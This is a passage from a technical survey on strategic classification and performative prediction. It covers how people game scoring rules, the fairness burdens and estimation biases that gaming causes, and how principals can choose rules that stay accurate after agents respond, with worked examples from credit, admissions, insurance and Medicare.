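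Suppose a lender wants to lend only to borrowers whose probability of repaying is at least 0.5. A loan is worth 1 to a borrower, and each 0.1 added to their apparent probability takes effort worth 0.5, so borrowers are willing to add up to 0.2. If the lender sets its cut-off at 0.5, everyone with a true probability of at least 0.3 gets a loan. If it raises the cut-off to 0.7, only those with a true probability of at least 0.5 get one. But a borrower at 0.6, who needed no effort under the lower cut-off, now has to spend effort worth 0.5, and a borrower at exactly 0.5 has to spend effort worth as much as the loan.

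Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general when appearing more qualified takes effort and appearing less qualified takes none. Any rule that is more accurate than the 0.5 cut-off once people have responded also imposes a higher burden. In the example, the lender's sensible cut-offs run from 0.5 to 0.7, and accuracy and burden both rise with the cut-off. Earlier work had concentrated on the two ends of the range. Milli and colleagues argue for considering the middle, for instance when an aid organisation decides who needs help after a disaster. Victims may find it very hard to change their features, but false claims use up scarce resources.

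The strictest cut-off is the most accurate only if everyone who would gain from gaming does it. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared the most accurate rules under a broad class of alternative models of behaviour, and proved that the standard assumption of perfect response leads to the rule with the highest social burden. A lender that overestimates how well people game therefore burdens honest borrowers with a stricter cut-off than it needs.

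All of this assumes that people change their features but not their chance of repaying. Milli and colleagues point out that the burden may be acceptable if the effort also makes some unqualified people qualified.

### When one group pays more to respond

Raising the cut-off can also widen the difference in burden between groups. Milli and colleagues prove this for two kinds of disadvantage. Qualified members of one group may look less qualified on paper, for example because a non-native speaker's job application contains more grammatical errors. Or the groups may look the same on paper, but one needs more effort to make the same change. If it needs κ times as much effort, the difference in burden is κ − 1 times the other group's burden, so it grows whenever that burden does.

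"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" uses 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming a constant cost per point, reaching the cut-off therefore cost them more on average, and the difference grew with every increase in the cut-off. It grew faster if Black borrowers also faced a higher cost per point. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the costs are assumed, so the study doesn't measure what borrowers spend to raise their scores.

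Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, asked who ends up on the wrong side of the decision. Their principal knows each group's costs but must use one rule for everyone, as discrimination law often requires. Suppose the feature runs from 0 to 1 and people with at least 0.5 are qualified. Acceptance is worth enough for members of group A to raise their feature by up to 0.2, while members of group B, who pay twice as much, raise theirs by at most 0.1. The possible cut-offs then give these results:

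| Cut-off | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | wrongly admits 0.40 to 0.50 | no errors |
| 0.65 | wrongly admits 0.45 to 0.50 | wrongly rejects 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | no errors | wrongly rejects 0.50 to 0.60 |

A cut-off outside this range would only add errors. Whichever cut-off the principal chooses within the range, every mistake either helps the group with lower costs or hurts the group with higher costs. Hu and colleagues prove this for any single feature whose cost increases with its value, and for several features if the costs are linear. A rule that must treat the groups alike therefore cannot achieve Hardt and colleagues' near-perfect accuracy when the groups have different costs.

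Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group, for example by paying for test preparation, can backfire. In their example, the qualifying level is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, because the same score can mean different things in different groups. Without a subsidy, the principal sets the cut-off at about 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly but wrongly admits members of group A with features between 0.272 and 0.4.

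When the principal can offer a subsidy, its best plan is to pay about 44 per cent of group B's costs and raise the cut-off to about 0.546. It now classifies group A perfectly but wrongly rejects members of group B between 0.3 and 0.348. Those who still get in pay more than before, despite the subsidy. The example's cost functions imply that a candidate at 0.35 used to pay 0.47 and now pays 0.99. No candidate in either group is better off, and some in both are worse off, while the principal gains because it makes fewer errors.

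The higher cut-off causes the harm, since the subsidy alone would have reduced group B's costs. Hu and colleagues note that a principal can avoid this harm by keeping its rule unchanged when it introduces the subsidy. They prove only that subsidies can cause such harm, and give several examples, so subsidies may still help in other cases.

### Designing for fairness when behaviour responds

People with nearly the same starting score can fare very differently under a cut-off, even if raising their scores by a given amount takes them the same effort. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 10, someone starting at 8.58 gives up and is rejected, while someone starting at 8.59 puts in effort worth almost as much as the prize and gets in. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves that any fixed cut-off that still separates people creates such a jump in both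 the decision and the effort.

They propose drawing the cut-off at random, from a distribution that isn't too concentrated at any point. Similar people then have similar chances of acceptance and similar average costs. The principal can find the most accurate distribution of this kind with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. But in their cost formula each person responds to the cut-off actually drawn, so the two neighbours' chances and costs are similar only before the draw. A linear score avoids the jump without a lottery, because people with the same G make the same effort wherever they start.

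A linear score can still give groups unequal reasons to improve. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies a linear rule with quadratic costs. An outside party, such as a regulator, decides which features are desirable to improve. The principal then limits how much the groups may differ in the effort they put into those features, and the paper bounds the resulting loss in accuracy or welfare. In calculations with the data on American adults that Bechavod and colleagues also used, the loss was largest when the groups already differed in the desirable features. This makes sense because, with a single rule, the principal can narrow such a gap only by changing both groups' incentives.

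Fairness requirements can change behaviour. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites Estornell and colleagues' (2023) finding that, once agents respond, group fairness constraints can reverse the unfairness they were meant to remove. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) considers cases where similar people expect similar decisions. An applicant may then copy an accepted peer, so each person's response depends on who else has applied.

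Penn and Patty (2026) show in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that two common fairness requirements can be compatible when people respond to a rule by changing their real behaviour, such as whether they comply with tax law. The requirements are that error rates should be equal across groups and that a favourable decision should be equally reliable for each group. When behaviour is fixed and the groups comply at different rates, an imperfect rule generally cannot meet both. It can meet both if its incentives equalise compliance across the groups.

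In their model, a person complies if the cost is less than the value of a favourable decision times the amount by which complying raises the chance of getting one. Suppose that in both groups, compliant people have an 80 per cent chance of a favourable decision and others have a 30 per cent chance. If the decision is worth 2, everyone with a cost below 1 complies. Suppose also that costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Then 84 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second comply, and a favourable decision is correct 93 per cent of the time in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. Making the decision worth 4 to the second group raises its compliance to 84 per cent and removes the difference between the groups.

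The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as in this example. They compare it to income-based fines, which already attach different penalties to the same offence. In the regression model, the equivalent would be multiplying θ by a larger number for one group. But since each group's net gain is greatest at θ*, raising the stakes above that level for the disadvantaged group would make its members put more effort into the extra improvement than it is worth.

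## Finding the bias in estimates made from manipulated features

When a principal publishes a rule and later refits its regression, it uses data that the rule has changed. Whether the new coefficients are wrong depends on what the principal wants them to measure. It may want to know how the outcome varies with agents' baseline features, which is what a regression would have estimated if no one had responded to the rule. Or it may want the true coefficients θ*. The two can be very different. For the household books in the earlier example, the first is positive and the second is zero.

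With one feature, an agent's observed value is x = b + wθ, and the OLS slope is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). The size of the bias depends on how w varies between agents and on whether y depends on x or only on b.

### When everyone moves by the same amount

Suppose the outcome equals the baseline plus random noise, and every agent has w = 2. Before the principal announces a rule, the regression has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the principal announces θ = 1, every feature rises by 2 while the outcomes stay the same. The old regression's predictions are now 2 too high for everyone. A regression fitted to the new data has an intercept of −2 and the same slope of 1, because the differences between agents have not changed.

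In the model of *Strategic Feature Selection*, all agents also make the same change. If the principal keeps its old intercept, its mean squared error increases by (θᵀGθ)², the square of the rise in score. The rule (0.5, 0.5) in the earlier example raised scores by 1.25, so it would add about 1.56. Correcting the intercept removes all of this added error.

### When some agents game more than others

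Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, mainly study agents whose gaming ability differs. Their principal wants to estimate the baseline itself, so gaming changes the feature but not the outcome. If b and w are uncorrelated, the OLS slope is

Var(b) / (Var(b) + θ²Var(w)).

The numerator is the same as without gaming, because the amount an agent adds, θw, is unrelated to its baseline. The denominator grows because gaming increases the feature's variance. If both variances are 1, the slope is 1 with no rule, 0.8 when θ = 0.5, and 0.5 when θ = 1. With gaming, a high value of x comes partly from a high baseline and partly from a high w, so each extra point is weaker evidence of a high baseline.

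Measurement error causes the same shrinkage. A noisy thermometer, for example, weakens the estimated effect of temperature. Unlike the thermometer's error, which has a fixed size, the noise here grows when the principal raises the weight. In this example, the feature also explains only 50 per cent of the variation in baselines when θ = 1, down from 100 per cent, so the principal loses accuracy even after it refits.

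The slope of 0.5 still gives the best linear predictions on the data that θ = 1 produced. But if the principal publishes 0.5 as its new weight, agents manipulate their features less and the best slope becomes 0.8. The next section follows this cycle of refitting.

A correlation between b and w can change the result. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in admissions, because well-off families can pay for both good schooling and test preparation. They think a negative one is plausible among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on quality. Writing C for the covariance of b and w, the slope becomes

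(Var(b) + θC) / (Var(b) + θ²Var(w) + 2θC).

Gaming can raise a coefficient. With both variances equal to 1 and θ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.71, but a correlation of −0.8 gives 1.33. In the negative case, agents with low baselines game the most and catch up with the others. This narrows the spread of the features, so a one-point gap between two agents' features corresponds to a larger gap in their baselines.

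The principal may also care about w itself. If the ability to prepare for a test helps a student in later courses, a feature that has become less informative about the baseline may have become more informative about something else the principal values.

### When background affects both the feature and the outcome

If changing the feature does affect the outcome, y = θ*x + o. The OLS slope is then

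θ* + Cov(x, o) / Var(x).

The second term is the bias. It arises when agents with a high value of the feature also tend to have a high value of o, the unseen part of the outcome. In university admissions, family background can create this correlation.

Suppose y = 0.5x + o and applicants come from two groups of equal size. Advantaged applicants have an average baseline of 1, with w = 2 and o = 1. Disadvantaged applicants have an average baseline of 0, with w = 1 and o = 0. The baseline has a variance of 1 within each group.

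Before the university announces a rule, the groups' average features differ by 1. This gap adds 0.25 to the within-group variance of 1, so Var(x) = 1.25, and Cov(x, o) = 0.25. The bias is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, so the OLS slope is 0.70 instead of the true coefficient of 0.5. If the university announces θ = 1, the advantaged applicants' average feature rises to 3 and the disadvantaged applicants' to 1. The table shows this case and two others.

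| Announced weight | Gap between group averages | Cov(x, o) | Var(x) | OLS slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.56 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.70 |

Most of the bias comes from the applicants' backgrounds and would exist even if no one had read the rule. Responding to the rule adds at most 0.05 to the bias in this example. At θ = 1, the feature's covariance with o has doubled, but its variance has also grown, which limits the increase in bias. A university that looked only at how far its coefficient had moved would miss four fifths of the error.

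More applicants would not remove the bias either. In the simulated admissions data of Harris and colleagues, the OLS error stayed constant over 5,000 rounds. If the university could include each applicant's group in the regression, the slope would be exactly 0.5, because o is the same for everyone within a group. But real backgrounds rarely fall into two recorded categories. Harris and colleagues instead vary the scoring rule and use it as an instrument, a method described in a later section.

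With several features, the appendix to their paper gives the OLS estimate as

θ̂ = θ* + (Σ xₜxₜᵀ)⁻¹ Σ xₜoₜ,

where the sums run over agents t. If the regression also fits an intercept, the same formula holds with x and o measured from their averages. Since xₜ = bₜ + Gₜθ, the last sum has one part, Σ bₜoₜ, that exists without a rule and another, Σ Gₜθoₜ, that the agents' responses add. To show that the bias need not vanish, Harris and colleagues take agents whose first baseline feature equals o and whose others are zero. The part without a rule then contains the sum of the squares of o, which is positive unless every o is zero.

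The inverse matrix can spread the error to features that are uncorrelated with o. Suppose two features, a coursework mark and a test mark, each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each other. The coursework mark has a covariance of 0.3 with o, and the test mark has none. OLS then overestimates the effect of coursework by 0.4 and underestimates that of the test by 0.2. The test gets too little weight because test marks tend to be high when coursework marks are high, and the regression already gives coursework too much weight. Checking each feature separately for a link with family background would therefore not reveal every wrong coefficient.

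### When a feature stands in for a hidden cause

Shavit and colleagues describe an insurer that can see whether a customer drives a minivan but not how defensively they drive. Minivan drivers are often parents who worry about their children, and tend to drive defensively. A regression on past data therefore gives the minivan a favourable weight, although the vehicle itself does not prevent accidents. That weight is useful for prediction until customers start buying minivans for the discount.

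Suppose the insurer has 100 customers, and defensive drivers cost it $400 a year less in claims. Twenty customers drive minivans, and 15 of them (75 per cent) are defensive. Of the other 80, 20 (25 per cent) are defensive. The regression therefore associates a minivan with $200 less in claims, and the insurer offers a discount of that size. Twenty of the other customers then buy minivans, and five of them are defensive. Now half of the 40 minivan drivers are defensive, compared with 25 per cent of the rest, and the estimated difference falls to $100. The insurer gives the new minivan owners $4,000 in discounts even though no one drives more safely.

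For a feature that can take any value, such as the number of miles driven, the slope weakens in this way only if agents respond unequally. In the model of Shavit and colleagues, a fraction p of agents respond, each by the same amount s. If the hidden cause does not change, this adds p(1 − p)s² to the variance of the feature. The slope therefore falls most when half the agents respond. When all of them respond, the slope stays the same and only the intercept changes.

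Responding to a scoring rule can also change the hidden cause of the outcome. In another of the paper's examples, a customer who buys a new car drives more defensively to protect it. Car ownership has a true coefficient of zero, but customers who bought a car because of the rule now have fewer accidents. If other customers do not respond, a new regression will give car ownership a favourable weight. That weight measures the effect of what people did to obtain the feature, so it could change if they obtained it another way.

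### When strategic changes make the estimates better

OLS is unbiased if the principal sees every feature that affects the outcome and the remaining noise averages zero at every combination of feature values. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* proves that, under these conditions, agents' responses can help the principal recover the true coefficients by regression.

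Differences in ability halved the slope in Frankel and Kartik's model, but when the outcome follows x, the slope is correct and these differences make the estimate more precise. If b and θw are again uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the responses double the variance of the feature, so the principal needs only half as many agents to estimate the coefficient with the same precision.

Strategic changes can also separate features that used to move together. In *Gaming Helps!*, a university finds that high-school grades and the make of car in which parents arrive for a visit both predict success. For simplicity, suppose that the two features have always been equal on suitable scales, and that θ* = (1, 0), so only grades affect the outcome. The rules (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) then fit the old data equally well. If the university publishes (0.5, 0.5), an applicant with features (3,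 3) may rent a better car and arrive with (3, 5). The score rises to 4, but the outcome is still 3. Among rules whose weights sum to 1, only (1, 0) predicts this outcome correctly.

The university learns only about features that applicants change. If three features had always been equal to each other and applicants changed only their grades, the university would learn the weight on grades, but it couldn't tell whether the other two weights were 5 and −5 or both 0. The paper proves that the estimates for changed features become accurate as more applicants change them, but it doesn't prove this for unchanged features.

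Regular refitting does not always lead people to try every feature. Suppose that θ* = (1, 2), that everyone starts at (0, 0), and that the first rule makes it worthwhile to change only the first feature. The data then determine only the first weight, and a common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which are (1, 0). No one has a reason to change the second feature, so the principal never discovers that it matters more. The paper solves this statistical problem by adding a large weight in a direction that the data have not yet covered, but a lender might find it hard to defend a large weight for which it has no evidence.

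The result also depends on agents making genuine changes. According to the paper, cheating in an exam, for example, does not help show which features matter. The result does not cover applicants whose background affects both their ability to respond and their later success, as in the example with two groups.

### Signs a principal can check

A principal can begin by comparing the rise in average scores with the rise in average outcomes. Suppose the university in the two-group example publishes the slope of 0.70 from its old data. The average feature then rises by 1.05 and the average score by about 0.74, but the average outcome rises by only 0.53.

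In the American Medicare Advantage programme, for example, the government pays private insurers more for patients whose recorded diagnoses give them a higher risk score. Insurers respond by recording more diagnoses or more severe ones, which is called upcoding. *Strategic Feature Selection* cites a projection by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission that upcoding would cost $40 billion in 2025, with no clear benefit to patients. In 2024, the government's Medicare agency dropped protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the payment model to make its payments less sensitive to upcoding.

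A rule can be unsound even when the average score matches the average outcome. In the previous section, the rule (0.2, 0.2) raised both scores and outcomes by 0.2, although the second feature had no effect on outcomes. The rule put too little weight on the first feature, which offset the weight it put on the second.

Coefficients that drift after publication are another sign, but they are hard to interpret. The slope can fall, rise or stay the same depending on who responds, and other changes can also move it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates external causes, such as an ageing population, from changes that the model causes. It also distinguishes a change in the features alone from a change in the relationship between features and outcomes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that standard methods for detecting drift cannot show whether a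 model caused it, and proposes a detector designed to do so. The paper tested the detector on three datasets with model-caused drift added, so its performance on real cases remains uncertain.

Residuals, the actual outcomes minus the predicted ones, may differ by group. In the university example, they average as follows when the university predicts with its old regression:

| | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
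|---|---|---|
| Before publication | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| After publication | +0.12 | −0.54 |

The gap before publication shows that background affects the outcome in ways the feature does not capture. After publication, both averages fall because the weight of 0.70 is above the true weight of 0.5. The advantaged applicants' average falls by 0.28 and the disadvantaged applicants' by 0.14, because the advantaged move their features twice as far. A principal that looked only at the gap would see it narrow from 0.80 to 0.66 and might conclude that the rule had become fairer.

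One can make the same comparison between the organisations that report the data. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes flagging the health insurers most prone to gaming, so that the government can direct its limited audits at them.

None of these signs separates false reports from real changes in the features. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by checking for the effects a feature should have. An invented diagnosis, for example, does not lead to treatment as a real illness does. Suppose that, in data from before the rule, the illness raises the chance of a certain treatment by 60 percentage points. If patients with the recorded diagnosis at one insurer are only 45 points more likely to receive the treatment than other patients, the estimated share of false diagnoses is (60 − 45)/60, or 25 per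 cent.

This simple version assumes that the illness has the same effect on everyone. The full method allows the effect to vary with patients' recorded characteristics, but it assumes that these characteristics account for any other link between illness and treatment. It also needs data from people who had no reason to misreport. For Medicare Advantage, Zapzalka and colleagues suggest using claims that the government pays directly. The estimate becomes unreliable if the feature has little effect on the later event, so they recommend using the event most strongly linked to the feature.

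### Models pretrained on data without gaming

A more powerful model may not avoid these errors. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* examines models such as TabPFN, which learn from many artificial datasets and can then make predictions for a new table of labelled examples without further training. The artificial datasets don't include people who respond to the model.

The paper tested these models on public datasets after using a formula for how people would respond to alter 80 per cent of the test cases. It kept every correct label the same, so all the changes were gaming. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for two datasets. SPN is the method the paper proposes.

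| Model | Adults' incomes: original | Adults' incomes: altered | Credit: original | Credit: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 85.3 | 82.6 | 75.8 | 71.3 |
| XGBoost | 89.8 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 91.0 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| SPN | 89.9 | 89.8 | 80.1 | 80.3 |

TabPFN lost about six percentage points on both datasets. XGBoost, a standard method that learns each dataset from scratch, lost slightly more on the income data. This suggests that the loss comes from using unaltered examples to predict altered cases, whether or not the model was pretrained.

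The paper also states a theorem that if pretraining does not cover some of the situations that gaming creates, the average error cannot fall below a fixed level, however many examples the model is given. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because the bound it derives shrinks to zero as the table of examples grows. The bound is still positive for tables of limited size, which are all that these models can take as input.

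SPN uses the same pretrained TabPFN but adds an altered copy of each labelled example to the table, with the same label. This almost eliminated the loss. The method needs a prediction of how people will respond, but not an exact one. With incorrect or incomplete versions of the response formula, accuracy on the income data stayed between 88.7 and 89.4 per cent. The method also makes a stronger assumption, that people's true labels stay the same when they change their features. If a driving course makes people safer, an altered example with the old label would teach the model to ignore a real improvement.

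## Choosing a rule that predicts accurately after agents respond

A principal that wants accurate predictions can set its weights in three ways. It can keep the rule it fitted before anyone responded, which Frankel and Kartik call the naive rule. It can refit on each new group of agents until the weights stop changing, which gives a fixed-point rule. Or it can work out how agents would respond to every possible rule, publish the one that would have the smallest error after they respond, and keep to it even if different weights would fit the new data better. Economists call keeping to the published rule commitment.

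### One feature and three rules

Suppose the outcome equals an agent's baseline b, so gaming changes the feature but not the outcome. With one feature, the agent ends at x = b + wθ. Suppose also that b and w are uncorrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that the principal adjusts its intercept so that scores are right on average. Measured from its average, the error in an agent's score is

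θ(b + wθ) − b = θ²w − (1 − θ)b,

and the average squared error is

(1 − θ)²Var(b) + θ⁴Var(w).

The first term arises because a weight below 1 understates real differences between agents. The second arises because the score also rewards gaming. It contains the fourth power of θ because a larger weight makes agents game more and increases the effect of each unit of gaming on the score.

Before publication, regression gives a weight of 1. If the principal publishes that weight, the squared error is 1.00, the same as if it gave everyone the same score. A fixed-point rule has a weight θ equal to the slope that regression finds in the data produced under that rule. The shrinkage formula in the previous section gives this slope as 1/(1 + θ²), so the fixed-point weight is about 0.68 and the error is 0.318. Minimising the error directly gives a weight of 0.59 and an error of 0.289.

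Frankel and Kartik divide the error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if the principal used the best linear weight for the data it receives. Misallocation is the additional error from using a different weight.

| Rule | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
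| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

Most of the gain in this example comes from taking gaming into account at all. Moving from the naive rule to the fixed point removes 0.68 of the squared error, and committing removes another 0.03.

### What repeated refitting does

A principal that starts with a weight of 1 and keeps refitting gets 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73, 0.65, 0.70 and so on. The weights alternate above and below 0.68 because a high weight leads to more gaming, which lowers the next estimate, and a low weight has the opposite effect. Each weight is roughly 60 per cent as far from 0.68 as the one before.

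Refitting picks the rule that best fits the data produced under the previous rule, which need not be the most accurate rule once agents respond to it. The first five rules have errors of 1.00, 0.31, 0.45, 0.29 and 0.36. The fourth, with a weight of 0.61, is almost as accurate as the best committed rule, but the principal abandons it because refitting to the data it produced gives a weight of 0.73.

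The swings die out only if agents' abilities are similar enough. When Var(b) = 1 and the fixed-point weight is θ, a small departure from the fixed point is multiplied by −2(1 − θ) at the next step. The swings therefore shrink only if θ is above 0.5, which requires Var(w) to be below 4. When Var(w) is above 4, the weights end up alternating between two values.

With Var(w) = 6.25, for instance, the two values are 0.8 and 0.2. Data generated under a weight of 0.8 give a slope of 1/(1 + 6.25 × 0.64) = 0.2, and data generated under a weight of 0.2 give a slope of 0.8. The errors are 2.60 and 0.65 respectively, so on average the principal does worse than if it had ignored the feature. The fixed point at 0.45 has an error of 0.55, but full refitting does not converge to it. A principal that moved only halfway to each new estimate would reach it within a few rounds.

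### Why the best committed rule uses less of the data

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is lower than every positive fixed-point weight. At a fixed point, misallocation is at its minimum of zero, so lowering the weight slightly adds very little of it. Lowering the weight also reduces gaming, which makes the feature more informative, and for a small reduction this gain is larger than the added misallocation. In the example, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.66 cuts the information loss by 0.014 and adds only 0.002 of misallocation.

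The fixed point solves θ = 1/(1 + θ²Var(w)), and the best committed weight solves θ = 1/(1 + 2θ²Var(w)). A principal that refits shrinks its weight in response to the variance from gaming, but takes that variance as given. The factor of 2 appears when the principal commits, because it also accounts for how its weight affects the variance.

This reason for shrinking a coefficient holds however many agents the principal observes. When b and w are uncorrelated, the best committed weight ranges from just below the fixed point, if abilities hardly differ, to 79 per cent of it, if they differ enormously. Agents also benefit from the committed rule. In the example, their average cost of effort is a quarter lower than under the fixed point.

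The rule is difficult to keep to because the principal can reduce its error by changing the weight after agents respond. Once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their data gives 0.74. If the principal scores them with 0.74, its error falls from 0.289 to 0.258, because they can no longer change their behavior. But if the next group expects 0.74, its members game more and the error rises to 0.370. Further refitting leads to the fixed point, where the error is 0.318. Switching therefore reduces the error by 0.031 for one group, but at the fixed point the error is 0.029 higher for every group than if the principal had kept to 0.59.

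Competition can make commitment impossible. Borrowers respond to how lenders in general use credit data, so a small bank that gives the data less weight does little to reduce gaming and makes worse decisions than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore see the fixed point as the likely outcome in a competitive market, and commitment as an option for a government or a dominant firm such as Google or Amazon. They infer that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more, but they do not test this.

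Their result is about the fixed point, and the best committed weight can exceed the naive one when agents with low baselines game the most. For example, if the correlation between b and w is −0.8, the committed weight is above 1 whenever the standard deviation of w is less than 0.4 times that of b. Commitment can also help much more when the correlation is negative. As the correlation approaches −1, the fixed point is in some cases barely better than ignoring the feature, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

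The advice can reverse if the principal has other aims. A college that also values the ability to prepare for a test may want to predict a weighted average of b and w. If b and w are uncorrelated, it should commit to more than the fixed-point weight once w makes up more than about 38 per cent of that average. A principal that wants agents to work harder may prefer a higher weight too, while a government that cares about the effort people waste on gaming should choose a weight even lower than the one that predicts best.

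### A credit score that hides its ingredients

A lender that cannot commit to a scoring rule may still benefit if an intermediary commits to one. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) models such an intermediary, like the American credit-scoring company FICO. The intermediary sees a borrower's features, combines them by a fixed rule, and gives the lender only the resulting score. The lender then uses the score as it likes.

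The lender can rescale the score, so it will take the score at face value only if a regression of the outcome on the score has a slope of 1. Ball calls this condition obedience. It is easier to satisfy than the fixed-point condition, which requires every weight to match a regression on the separate features. With a single feature, the intermediary makes no difference, since the lender can work out the feature from a linear score. If there are several features, the intermediary can give some less weight than that regression would and others more, while keeping the score right on average.

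Suppose each of two features has a baseline equal to the borrower's quality plus independent noise, and that quality and both noises have a variance of 1. No one can change the first feature, but borrowers' ability to change the second has a variance of 100. The possible outcomes are:

| Arrangement | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender sees both features | 0.429 | 0.142 | 0.429 |
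| The lender sees only the score | 0.458 | 0.119 | 0.423 |
| The lender commits to a rule | 0.441 | 0.117 | 0.422 |

The best weights for the data that the intermediary's score produces would be 0.414 and 0.171. The score therefore overweights the feature that no one can change and underweights the other. A lender that sees the features would correct this, but one that sees only the score cannot tell which feature produced it.

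Here the score achieves nearly all the benefit of full commitment. It achieves less of it in Ball's illustrative example, in which borrowers can change both features and the standard deviations of their abilities are 1 and 2. The errors for the three arrangements are 0.3770, 0.3764 and 0.3747. Both gains are small, and they disappear if the lender can also obtain the borrower's file.

Ball proves that, when the features' errors are unrelated, a feature is more underweighted relative to the weight that best fits the resulting data if people differ more in their ability to change it, or if its baseline is more informative about quality. The second condition matters because an informative feature carries a large weight, which gives people more reason to game it. In credit scoring, Frankel and Kartik suggest shifting weight from the share of available credit a borrower is using to the length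 of the borrower's credit history, if the history is harder to manipulate.

### When effort also changes the outcome

If changing a feature affects the outcome, a rule can be accurate either because few people respond or because it predicts the effect of their response correctly. Shavit and colleagues divide prediction error accordingly. Apart from noise that no rule can remove, it consists of:

- the error the rule would make on the baseline features, if no one had responded
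- the squared error in predicting how agents' responses change their outcomes.

The division requires agents' changes to be unrelated to their baselines. If features are measured from their averages, everyone has the same G, and the intercept stays fixed, the second part is ((θ − θ*)ᵀGθ)², the squared gap between the rise in score and the rise in outcome. For the rule (0.5, 0.5) in the earlier example, the score rose by 1.25 and the outcome by 0.5, so this part is 0.56.

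The same division applies to a single feature when w varies and the principal adjusts its intercept. If θ₀ is the regression slope before publication, and b and w are again uncorrelated, the error is

(θ − θ₀)²Var(b) + θ²(θ − θ*)²Var(w).

The first term is smallest at θ₀. The second term is zero at θ = 0, where no one makes an effort, and at θ = θ*, where each agent's score rises by as much as its outcome, and it is positive in between. The error can therefore fall, rise and fall again as the weight increases. This means the problem is not convex, and a method that always moves towards lower error may stop at a rule that is far from the best.

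Suppose a school uses hours of tutoring to predict grades. Tutoring raises grades (θ* = 1), but struggling students get more of it, so the slope in past data is only 0.4. Let Var(b) = 1 and Var(w) = 16, which makes students' responses very unequal.

| Weight | How the school might arrive at it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ignoring tutoring | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | finding the lowest error of all | 0.15 |
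| 0.4 | keeping the old regression | 0.92 |
| 0.96 | refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.34 |

A search that starts at 1 and moves towards lower error also stops at about 0.96. The most accurate rule almost ignores tutoring, even though tutoring improves grades, because rewarding it would create large differences between students that the school could not predict well. A school that wanted to raise grades would choose a different rule.

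Shavit and colleagues show that the principal can still find the best rule efficiently if the old regression overestimates the effect of agents' responses, because the best rule then lies in a region where the error is convex. Their method tries a series of rules and compares average scores with average outcomes. If a rule gives scores that are too low on average, the search replaces that rule's error with the error it would have made on ungamed data, which keeps the search from getting stuck. The method has no such guarantee in the tutoring example, where a slope of 0.4 underestimates an effect of 1.

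Another approach is to follow the slope of the error and accept the lowest point nearby. Harris and colleagues derive this slope, or gradient, for agents who all have the same effort conversion matrix. If ŷ is the predicted outcome, the gradient is

2(𝔼[(ŷ − y)x] + 𝔼[ŷ − y]G(θ − θ*)).

Ordinary regression uses only the first term, which treats the features as fixed. The second term accounts for how changing the rule would change the features and outcomes. Without it, the principal may adjust its weights in the wrong direction. In the tutoring example, a regression on data from a weight of 0.2 gives a new weight of 0.63, but raising the weight even to 0.3 increases the error from 0.45 to 0.72. In a one-feature simulation by Harris and colleagues, the corrected method reached the best rule from a starting weight of 0.5, but the uncorrected method did not.

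The correction requires estimates of G and θ*, and the next section explains how to obtain them. It also assumes that everyone has the same E, which limits its use. Under that assumption, all agents' features and outcomes move by the same amounts, so a principal that can adjust its intercept can keep its old slopes. If abilities differ, as in the tutoring example, the second term depends on how agents' errors are related to their abilities, which the principal does not see.

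### Performative prediction

Refitting raises the same questions whenever a published prediction changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this wider subject, of which strategic classification is a special case. Predictions can change the data even when no one is gaming them. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system whose recommended route becomes congested because drivers follow the advice.

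Researchers call the fixed-point rule performatively stable. It has the smallest possible error on the data it produces, if those data are treated as fixed. They call the best committed rule performatively optimal, because it has the smallest error when every candidate rule is judged on the data that it would itself produce. Anagnostides and colleagues compare the stable rule to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds best to the other, and the optimal rule to the leader's choice in a Stackelberg game.

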